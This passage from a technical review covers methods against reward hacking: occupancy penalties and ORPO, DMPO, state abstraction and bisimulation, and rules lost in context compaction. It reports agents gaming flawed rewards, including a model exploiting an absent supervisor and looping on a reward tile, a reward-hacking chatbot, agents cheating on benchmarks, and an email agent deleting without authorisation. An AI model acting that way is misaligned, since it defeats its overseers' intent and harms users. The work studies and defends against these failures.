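Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a proof. If the two leaving probabilities are 1 − γ and 2(1 − γ), a penalty on action probabilities shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, while the loss of time in the good state stays at about a third. They show that no such penalty can guarantee that raising the penalised score won't lower the true reward. This holds for KL, chi-squared and the wider family of divergences they belong to, however the developer scales the penalty.

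They found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent sets insulin doses and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step. This barely changes its action probabilities, but the shortfalls accumulate and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

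### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The penalty needs the ratio μ_π/μ_ref for every pair, and nobody can tabulate this for a realistic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or the reference policy. Its output d(s,a) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{ref}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big].$$

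If a pair is three times as common under the new policy as under the reference policy, the best estimate of the odds that it came from the new policy is three to one. The ideal output is the logarithm of those odds, log(μ_π/μ_ref), so exponentiating it gives the ratio μ_π/μ_ref.

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Collect runs from the new policy and from the reference policy.
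2. Train the discriminator on both sets.
3. Estimate chi-squared as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the new policy's pairs.
4. Replace each reward R̃(s,a) with R̃(s,a) − (λ/√χ²)(eᵈ − 1).
5. Update the new policy on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The correction in the fourth step comes from differentiating the penalty. It lowers the reward for pairs that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward for pairs it visits less often. If the disk program always deletes and λ is 0.196, the reward for Purging and Lost drops from 1 to 0.21, while the reward for Full rises from 0 to 0.13. The program therefore loses reward in Purging, one step before the payroll disappears, even though nobody has marked Purging as dangerous.

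Exponentiating a network's output magnifies its errors. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the correction and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate chi-squared. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. Raising or lowering the cap tenfold made little difference. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output matched the exact log ratios well.

### What the penalties achieved in five environments

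Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, including the traffic and glucose simulators. In the third, a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political cost. In the fourth, a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and every tomato looks watered from a sprinkler square. The fifth is a chatbot trained on human preferences. Its proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

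They tried a range of penalty weights, with five training runs for each. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
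| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalties helped most in glucose control. Without a penalty, the trained agent did far worse than the reference policy, and the action penalties only brought it back to roughly the reference policy's level. The occupancy penalties closed most of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. They helped much less in the pandemic simulator, where even the best result was still far from −2.65.

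The table also shows that the definition of a state matters even when states are easy to describe. Leaving actions out of the occupancy made the chi-squared penalty slightly better in the pandemic simulator but removed nearly all of its gain in traffic.

The results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight using the true reward. A developer who guessed the weight badly could do much worse. In glucose control, the state-action chi-squared penalty scored −47.5 at a weight of 0.01 but −113.3 at 0.05, worse than the reference policy.

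The chatbot experiment has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty coincide. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a conversation as one prompt and one response, and both policies receive the same prompts, so the ratio of their occupancies is the ratio of their response probabilities. Any gain therefore comes from using chi-squared instead of KL. The median gain was small, but chi-squared was more consistent. An AI judge preferred the chi-squared chatbots to the reference policy in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL chatbots' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five had learned to hack the reward.

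### When the discriminator misses unfamiliar states

A discriminator is least reliable where the penalty matters most, in states that the reference policy rarely or never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with ORPO still entered some of these states. They attribute this to undertraining, because the original code updates the discriminator only a few times per round. When they trained the discriminator longer and changed nothing else, the policies spent much less time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

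Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data. They detected no unvisited pairs in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they detect such pairs by extreme discriminator outputs and concede that the network may have missed rare events.

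They also replace the objective. Their agent maximises its reward under the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation r. With the proxy rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this becomes

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{ref})-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

For the disk program, the corresponding bound on the loss from always deleting is 0.061, tighter than the earlier 0.067. Across the five environments, the new policies beat ORPO on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. But the worst-case scores leave out runs that enter pairs the reference policy did not visit, where the worst case has no limit.

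### From chatbots to agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues predict that occupancy and action penalties will diverge for tool-using agents. This does not hold for KL divergence over full histories, where the two penalties stay proportional.

Chi-squared does differ. Theorem 5.1 holds, since a tree of histories is still a Markov decision process, but its guarantee becomes too weak to use. The agent that prefers one of two phrasings by 66 to 34 at every step, where its reference policy chooses evenly, differs from that policy only in wording. Each step contributes a factor of 1.1024, so with γ = 0.9 the chi-squared divergence over full histories is about 13. If r is 0.84 and the proxy reward hasn't changed, the theorem allows the true reward to fall by about 2.3 standard deviations. With γ = 0.99 the divergence is infinite, so the theorem allows a fall of any size.

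A coarser state can fix this. Merging states never increases a divergence, and the proof still works if both rewards depend only on the merged state. In the log-deletion example, training made the wrong sign ten times as likely and also changed the harmless ending of the command. Chi-squared over the full commands is 2.00, assuming the ending is chosen independently of the sign. It falls to 0.08, all of it due to the wrong sign, if the state records only which logs are gone.

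The choice of state also determines whether a developer needs a discriminator. If the state is the full history, the developer can calculate the ratio exactly from the probabilities that the two models assign to their actions. If the state is the condition of a server, this is impractical because countless histories lead to the same condition, so the developer has to estimate the ratio with a discriminator. The discriminator's input then becomes the state. If that input is a transcript, the discriminator can distinguish the two policies by their phrasing, and the penalty will apply to phrasing.

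So the prediction is right only for agents whose developers have found a suitable coarser state. The physiology provides one in the glucose simulator, but a shell session has no ready-made equivalent.

### Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization

Shi and colleagues put an occupancy constraint on language agents to improve task performance rather than safety. Their method, Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

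DPO starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty on actions. With β as the penalty's weight, that policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where r(s,a) is now the reward and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(s). When two responses answer the same prompt, the unknown Z(s) is the same for both and cancels in the comparison. Two long runs pass through different states, so their Z(s) terms don't cancel.

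Shi and colleagues therefore constrain occupancy instead of actions. The solution has the same form, with occupancies in place of action probabilities, but now a single constant Z covers all states. A longer run still contains more copies of log Z, so they divide each run's total by the sum of its discount weights, after which the constants cancel. The environment's probabilities also cancel, as in the derivation for full histories. What remains is a loss that raises the following score for the better run relative to the worse one:

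$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

T is the number of steps in the run. With T = 10 and γ = 0.9, the first action has weight 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. As γ approaches zero, only the first action counts and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

The state s_t is the prompt followed by every action and observation so far. The occupancy constraint therefore changes how much each step counts, but the penalty still consists of action probabilities. If an agent erases a directory in one run and lists it in another, the formula treats the two steps alike unless their action ratios differ or someone has labelled one run as worse.

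Shi and colleagues motivate the constraint by describing an agent that makes a mistake and then steers back onto the expert's path. That works if different runs can share states. When states are full histories, they can't, because the record of the mistake stays in every later state. Shi and colleagues concede a related problem, which is that there may be no policy that produces their solution, because it rescales the occupancy of each history separately even though the occupancies of successive histories are linked. They call the loss a good approximation.

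They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on simulated shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). When the worse runs included repetitive or meaningless text, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. With Llama 2, DMPO scored 0.666 on WebShop against DPO's 0.641, but 0.433 on familiar household tasks against DPO's 0.474. With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 0.698 and 0.685 for a method that repeatedly gathers new runs and applies DPO.

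The benefits probably come from the weights and the correction for length. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the worse runs got longer, whereas DMPO's stayed fairly steady, and Shi and colleagues credit the length correction. The best γ was also smaller when the data was noisy, which fits the idea that ignoring messy late steps helps. The experiments measured task scores, not whether the trained agents stayed closer to the reference policy's states.

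Later methods have kept the history as the state. *SDPO* (2025) applies the same occupancy objective to agents in social conversations. It argues that the DMPO derivation counts the discount factor twice, and it compares selected segments of two conversations, with segment lengths that the developer can choose. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses the DMPO loss on agents that work in a command-line terminal, so it comes closest to an occupancy penalty on tool-using agents. It aimed to check that automatically generated practice environments give useful reward signals.

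*Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares individual actions instead of whole runs. At each state it takes from an expert's run, it trains the agent to prefer the expert's action over a wrong action that the agent would be likely to take there. It first discards candidates that amount to the same decision as the expert's, such as the same tool with the same arguments in another order. This is a modest step towards ignoring wording, but it applies only to actions, not states. It would probably still treat `-delete` and `-exec rm {} +` as different decisions, because the arguments differ.

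None of these methods penalises visits to conditions that several histories can share, such as "recent logs gone". The positive results for occupancy penalties in the table above therefore don't carry over to tool-using agents.

### When no penalty weight is right

A developer with a good list of states still has to choose λ. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) argue in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that there is often no right choice. They compare three policies. The frozen policy, which serves as the reference, was trained in a version of the task where hacking was impossible and then stopped learning. The hacking policy was trained on the flawed reward, and the intended policy was trained on the true reward.

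A useful λ must rank the intended policy above both of the others. Write J_F, J_H and J_O for the observed rewards of the frozen, hacking and intended policies, and D_H and D_O for the divergences of the last two from the frozen policy. If the hacking policy is further away than the intended one, λ has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}<\lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

Below this range the hacking policy scores highest, and above it the frozen policy does. Suppose the observed rewards are 5 for the frozen policy, 12 for hacking and 8 for the intended policy, and the divergences are 10 for hacking and 3 for the intended policy. Then any λ between 0.57 and 1 works. If the hacking policy's divergence is 4 instead, no λ works, because it would have to be both above 4 and below 1. And if hacking gets more observed reward than the intended policy while staying closer to the frozen one, no positive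 λ can make the intended policy score higher than hacking.

Opryshko and colleagues checked four gridworlds with ten training seeds each. They estimated rewards and occupancies from 1,000 runs per policy, and made the policies random in two ways. The softmax version chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, and the ε-greedy version takes a random action 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which some λ works.

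| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The test favours the penalty because each seed may use its own λ, and a λ that ranks three policies correctly might still favour a fourth that hacks. But it also puts the penalty at a disadvantage, because Opryshko and colleagues didn't train any agent with ORPO, which might have found a policy between the frozen and the intended one. Theorem 5.1 guarantees no more than that, since it only rules out doing worse than the reference policy. The results also depend heavily on how the policies were made random, as the Box Moving column shows.

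The reference policy matters too. In their own tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 with an occupancy penalty. They had trained their reference policy on the true reward and added some random actions to leave room for improvement. A frozen policy that was never trained on the full task is a harder and arguably more realistic starting point.

The percentages are not direct evidence about language agents, because the states were grid positions and none of the agents read text. But the inequality applies to any definition of state, and its worst case is easy to reach when states are full histories. In the log-deletion example, the harmless change of ending has a KL divergence of 0.51, while the tenfold rise in wrong deletions has a divergence of only 0.014. Suppose the developer wants the new ending, and a flawed reward function gives a small reward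 for it but a larger one for the wrong sign. The hacking policy then gets more reward and is also closer to the reference policy, so no weight λ ranks the two policies correctly. If the state records only which logs are gone, the new ending has zero divergence, and a large enough λ ranks them correctly.

Language models can exploit flawed rewards when a gridworld is presented as text. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models the grid as characters and a list of actions, but did not state the goal. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut reduces the observed reward only if a supervisor is watching, while the hidden reward penalises it either way. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4. In a boat race, the same model ended up stepping on and off one reward tile instead of going round the track, and continued after describing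 the oscillation in its reasoning.

Every step of that loop is a new state if states are full histories, but if states are board positions, the loop is just two squares whose share of the visits grows rapidly. An occupancy penalty could detect that growth if the reference policy normally completes laps. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward and found that the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. Larger models, different prompts, longer histories and finer credit for individual steps didn't fix it. Çağatan and Zhao didn't try an occupancy penalty, although their environments would suit one, since the agent reads text while the program running the game keeps a short, exact list of states.

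## What may be discarded when histories are merged into states

A shell session has no predefined list of states, so the developer has to choose an abstraction, a rule φ that assigns each history h to a state φ(h). Two histories merge when φ assigns them the same state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies abstractions by a yes-or-no test that every merged pair must pass. Stricter tests keep more of the information in the histories but leave more states.

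### What the classical tests preserve

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the tests from earlier work into one framework. The strictest preserves dynamics and rewards. As *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it, histories h₁ and h₂ may merge only if, for every action a and every merged state x,

$$r(h_1,a)=r(h_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{h'\in x}P(h'\mid h_1,a)=\sum_{h'\in x}P(h'\mid h_2,a).$$

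Each action must bring the same immediate reward after both histories, and the same chance of moving into each merged state.

A looser test merges two histories if they give every action the same value. Let Q*(h,a) be the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and acts optimally afterwards. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) requires that Q*(h₁,a) = Q*(h₂,a) for every a. The loosest test allows two histories to merge if the same action is optimal after both.

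| What must match | Two situations that may share a state |
|---|---|
| Dynamics and rewards | One run ended the correct log-deletion command with `-delete` and another with `-exec rm {} +`, and the servers are now identical |
| Action values | A restart takes five minutes on one server, and either no time or ten minutes, with equal chance, on another |
| Chosen action | The plus command is best on both servers, but only one has a backup in case the agent types the minus sign |

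The second example assumes that reward falls in proportion to downtime and that all other actions are worth the same on both servers. The merged state then reflects only an average, which doesn't show that a ten-minute outage is possible. In the third example, the merged state doesn't show how serious a mistake would be.

Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning over merged states yields an optimal policy for the original problem under the first two tests, but not always under the third, which is the loosest. In their grid world, a state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Preserving action values requires the position and the colour, because one action's cost depends on the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the position. Preserving the best action alone requires only X, but standard planning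 on X alone produces a suboptimal policy.

All the tests depend on which reward the developer uses. The disk program earns 1 per step in Tidy, Purging and Lost, and once it enters any of these three states, it stays among them. Even the strictest test therefore allows the three to be merged, and the resulting description no longer includes the payroll.

If the developer merges Tidy and Purging but keeps Lost separate, the merge fails the strictest test because only Purging leads to Lost. The chance of moving from the merged state to Lost then depends on the policy. It is 0.7% per step under the reference policy and 2.4% under a policy that always deletes. An estimate from the reference policy's logs would understate the always-delete policy's risk by a factor of more than three.

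Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact tests merge few states when no two situations are exactly alike, so they study merging similar states instead. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves bounds on lost performance even when the merged histories no longer form a Markov decision process. That helps with text histories, but the bounds concern reward, so they don't cover harm that the reward leaves out.

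### Bisimulation as a graded test

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This is again the strictest test. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, consider it too strict because transition probabilities are usually estimated. If deleting leads to Purging with probability 0.20 on one full disk and 0.21 on another, the two states aren't bisimilar, although they are nearly interchangeable.

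They replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. With the weights they suggest, it satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\}.$$

W_d is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Two states are therefore far apart if their immediate rewards differ or if they lead to states that are far apart.

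Suppose we use the true reward, which is 1 when the disk has space and the payroll exists. With γ = 0.9, Tidy and Lost are at distance 1. Purging is at distance 0.9 from Tidy and only 0.1 from Lost, even though the payroll still exists in Purging. The two full disks are at distance 0.008. With the stated reward, all distances between Tidy, Purging and Lost are zero.

Discounting weakens the warning, as it does with reachability values. If the job in Purging waited 50 steps before deleting the payroll, the distance between Purging and Tidy would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the two states would look almost the same. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define the distance without discounting, as the value of a game. One player picks actions that expose a difference between two states, and the other tries to match them. Under this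 definition, the distance between Tidy and Lost is infinite because their true rewards differ at every step forever. The distance between Tidy and a Purging state is also infinite for any finite delay.

Taking the maximum over all actions requires a lot of computation and is often pessimistic, so Zurek and colleagues also review a version that averages over the actions of one fixed policy. This version can discard differences that matter for safety. If the fixed policy never deletes files, a server with a backup and one without may have the same future under that policy, which makes the distance between them zero. Once they are merged, the state no longer records whether a backup exists, which would matter under a new policy that deletes files.

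Neither version is easy to apply to a shell session. Ferns and colleagues' algorithm needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities, and its running time grows with at least the fourth power of the number of states.

### Why merging lowers divergence

Let μ^φ be the occupancy after merging, so that the share of a merged state x is the sum of the shares of its histories. The data-processing inequality states that

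$$D(\mu^\varphi\,\|\,\mu_{ref}^\varphi)\le D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{ref}),$$

where D can be KL or chi-squared. Both divergences are averages, under the reference policy, of a convex function of the occupancy ratio u. The function is u log u for KL and (u − 1)² for chi-squared. The ratio for a merged state is the average of its histories' ratios, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each. Averaging before applying a convex function never gives a larger result than averaging afterwards, so merging cannot raise the divergence.

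The fall can hide a serious change. Suppose an operator requires the log-deletion agent to ask before it deletes anything. In one history the agent asks, gets approval and deletes the old logs. In the other it deletes the same logs without asking. The reference policy produces these histories 99% and 1% of the time, and the new policy produces each 50% of the time. Comparing histories gives

$$D_{KL}=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.61,\qquad\chi^2=\frac{0.5^2}{0.99}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}-1\approx24.3.$$

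If the state records only that the old logs are gone, both policies spend all their time in that one state. Both divergences are then zero, although the agent now breaks the rule fifty times as often.

Merging can also remove a false alarm. Suppose one policy always ends the correct command with `-delete` and the other always ends it with `-exec rm {} +`. Both commands delete the same logs, but their wording always differs, so the divergence between the policies' histories is infinite. If the state records only which logs are gone, the divergence is zero, as it should be.

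The chain rule for KL shows what the two cases have in common:

$$D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{ref})=D_{KL}(\mu^\varphi\,\|\,\mu_{ref}^\varphi)+\sum_x\mu^\varphi(x)\,\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{difference hidden inside }x}.$$

In both cases, merging hides the whole divergence inside one state, so a divergence computed afterwards cannot distinguish the rule-breaking from the change of wording.

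### When a safety bound survives

Let c(h) be the harm in history h, and let c̄(x) and c̄_ref(x) be the average harm in merged state x under the new policy and the reference policy. The rise in expected harm splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{ref}}[c]=\underbrace{\sum_x\big(\mu^\varphi(x)-\mu_{ref}^\varphi(x)\big)\bar c_{ref}(x)}_{\text{shift between merged states}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\mu^\varphi(x)\big(\bar c(x)-\bar c_{ref}(x)\big)}_{\text{shift within them}}.$$

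The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Theorem 5.1 bounds the first part in terms of the merged chi-squared divergence, but nothing bounds the second part. A bound based on merged divergence therefore holds for every new policy only if harm is constant within each merged state. In the approval example, where harm is 1 for deleting without asking and 0 otherwise, the first part is zero and the second is 0.49. In the wording example, both parts are zero.

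For an occupancy penalty, histories can be merged if their present harm is the same. Tidy and Purging meet this condition because the payroll still exists in both. After they are merged, the share of time in Lost stays exact, and chi-squared between the two disk policies drops only from 0.30 to 0.27.

A reachability filter needs to keep more of the history, because it must act before the harm occurs. Tidy has a safety value of +1 and Purging has −1, so no single value is correct for the merged state. With +1, the filter allows deletion, and with −1, it blocks archiving as well as deletion, because archiving can lead to Tidy. For this kind of filter, histories should share a state only if they have the same prospect of future harm.

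Merging also makes it easier to estimate a new policy's reward from an old policy's logs, but this use has its own conditions. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) defines such conditions, including that merged states have equal action values under the new policy. It also notes that how to find abstractions meeting some of these conditions remains unclear.

### Learning what an agent needs to remember

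Chittepu and colleagues search for compact states automatically. They hold the language agent fixed and learn a Python program φ that updates a state s at every step:

$$s_t=\varphi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The program produces each new state from its previous state, the latest observation o and the action that preceded o. The agent then sees the task instruction and the new state, but not the earlier history. The program is deterministic because random errors could build up once the original text is gone. Anything the program drops is lost unless the environment shows it again.

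The search rewards task success and charges for the text the agent has to read:

$$\max_\varphi\; J(\pi\circ\varphi)-\lambda T(\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi\circ\varphi)\ge0.9\,J(\pi_{full}).$$

Here J is the success rate, π∘φ is the agent using the compact state, π_full is the same agent reading its full history, and T is the average number of input tokens per step. A program must also use fewer tokens than the simple program that starts the search. With λ = 0.0005, saving 200 tokens per step counts as much as raising the success rate by ten percentage points.

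A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes each new program by changing one existing program or combining two. The fixed agent tries it on training tasks. If the program breaks a constraint, the model compares its runs with full-history runs, looks for missing information and attempts a repair, up to three times. The best version joins the population, and the cycle repeats. The first program met the constraints in only two of ten task families.

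Chittepu and colleagues tested the programs on household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld. The programs shortened the policy's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. Over three evaluation runs on 254 held-out tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with compact states and 80.2% with full histories. The difference of 1.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 5.3, so they detected no systematic change. A window of recent history with about the same number of tokens did ten points worse than the compact states, which suggests that the programs kept more useful information than the window did.

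The change in input varied widely between tasks. Input fell by only 7% in the family of tasks about placing two objects, and rose by 5% in a family of experiments on forces. In both families, the learned program simply kept the last 40 steps. Input fell by 95% in a longer navigation task, where full histories grow much larger.

Developers can read the programs, which makes these states easier to audit than a vector of numbers. The program for simple placement tasks records where the agent is, what it holds and which containers it has searched. Once the agent finds the target, the program deletes the list of places still to search.

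However, you can't tell how important a field is just by reading it. In tasks that require a clean object, Chittepu and colleagues hid the record of which objects were already clean. The agent had never explicitly mentioned that record, but its success rate fell from 73% to 4% because it kept cleaning the same object until time ran out.

### Why keeping task success isn't enough

Chittepu and colleagues compare their criterion with two stricter ones. Behaviour matching requires the agent's action probabilities to stay close to those it would have with the full history. They measure the gap as

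$$B(\varphi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[TV\big(\pi_{full}(\cdot\mid h_t),\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big],$$

where H is the number of steps, the average is over histories that the compact-state agent produces, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. Performance matching allows different actions but penalises any change in success. Their own criterion penalises only a fall in success. They prove that

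$$J(\pi_{full})-J(\pi\circ\varphi)\le|J(\pi_{full})-J(\pi\circ\varphi)|\le B(\varphi).$$

Changing the action probabilities at one step changes the chance of success by at most the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. Adding these maximums over the run gives the bound. Looser criteria allow more programs, so the smallest acceptable state cannot get larger.

The proof assumes only that success is a yes-or-no outcome of the whole run, so the same argument limits any increase in the chance that the agent deletes something without permission. If B is 0.02, that chance is at most two percentage points higher than with the full history. The limit is useful only for small gaps, since a distance of 0.01 at each of 40 steps already allows an increase of 40 points. Preserving the chance of success does not limit unauthorized deletions, because an agent can finish its task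 with or without permission.

Suppose the operator of the log-deletion agent forbids deletion without approval, then approves it for one server twenty commands into the run. If the operator approves every deletion in the training tasks, a record of approval never affects success in training. But the search objective penalizes a 20-token record as much as the loss of one percentage point of success, so the search will tend to remove it. The agent may then receive the same state on a server where the operator withholds approval as on one where the operator grants it. The agent can still see the original ban, because the task instruction stays in the prompt, but the ban doesn't show which server has approval.

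Chittepu and colleagues didn't measure safety outcomes, so their experiments don't show how often this happens. Better evidence comes from compaction, in which a program replaces a long prompt with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an email agent to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when asked to continue but not authorised to delete anything, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30.

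*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows, by editing summaries, that a missing rule can cause violations. One model broke a rule in 60% of runs when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was restored to the same summary. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% with the full history to 30% after compaction. Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, far more than violations of rules against plainly dangerous acts, which models often follow without a reminder.

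Task scores can stay flat even when summaries drop rules the agent was given. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how early compaction began and found little effect on the scores of two models with long context windows. But on a programming benchmark with rules against cheating, summaries omitted about one of the three rules at the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth. An agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but not the rules, which were only in the prompt. The missing rules don't explain why agents started cheating, though, because cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

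Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. In their own experiments, the summariser dropped constraints even when explicitly instructed to keep them.

A simple remedy is to store constraints outside the summary. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of such constraints on average, but a separate extractor that added them back kept over 90%. Chen reinserted the exact rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and saw no violations in the main test. The current status of a permission also has to be tracked, because an operator can grant it, restrict it to one server or withdraw it. The developer can track that status as a hand-chosen condition. A method that clusters histories by behaviour would also have to separate approved deletions from unapproved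 ones.

The experiment with hidden fields suggests a way to check a learned state. A developer could hide one field at a time and count unauthorised actions as well as failed tasks. The test would have to include tasks in which operators refuse or withdraw permission, since otherwise hiding the permission field would appear harmless.

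## Estimating state density from text embeddings

Text embeddings let a developer estimate state density without writing a rule for merging histories. An embedding model turns each history into a vector, and an estimator measures how many of the reference policy's vectors lie near that vector, so two histories can count towards each other's density without matching exactly.

The vector usually comes from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the final-layer hidden states over the T tokens of a response y to a prompt x:

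$$\bar h(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(x,y^{1:t}).$$

In their tests, averaging hidden states was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only that of the last or second-to-last token. They then use a random projection to shrink each vector to 512 numbers.

### Reversing the sign

Like the visit-count bonus, most of the estimators below come from work on exploration, where the training reward is r(s) + βν(s) and ν(s) is the novelty score of state s. Using them for safety means subtracting the novelty term instead of adding it, which gives r(s) − βν(s).

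Besides changing the sign, a safety method has to take its visit counts from the reference policy's runs and keep them fixed. Exploration methods usually count the current policy's own visits, so a state becomes familiar as the agent keeps returning to it. If a safety method did the same, the penalty for a dangerous state would shrink with every visit. The embedding model should stay fixed as well, because vectors from before and after an update aren't comparable. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) already takes its vectors from a frozen model.

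Mistaking a new state for a familiar one also has different consequences for exploration and safety. In exploration, the agent loses a chance to learn something, while a safety method that makes this error lets the agent enter the state without any penalty.

### Hashed counts

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, sort vectors into cells and count the visits to each cell. Their hash, SimHash, multiplies a state's vector g(s) by a matrix A of random numbers with k rows, and keeps only the signs of the results:

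$$\phi(s)=\mathrm{sgn}(A\,g(s))\in\{-1,1\}^k,\qquad \nu(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}}.$$

Here n(φ(s)) is the number of recorded states with the same code as s. Dividing it by the total number of recorded states gives a density estimate.

Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and the sign shows which side of the plane the vector is on. Two vectors at an angle θ are on the same side with probability 1 − θ/π, so they have the same k-bit code with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. With 16 rows, this probability is about 40% for vectors 10 degrees apart and 1 in 65,536 for vectors at right angles. More rows make the cells smaller.

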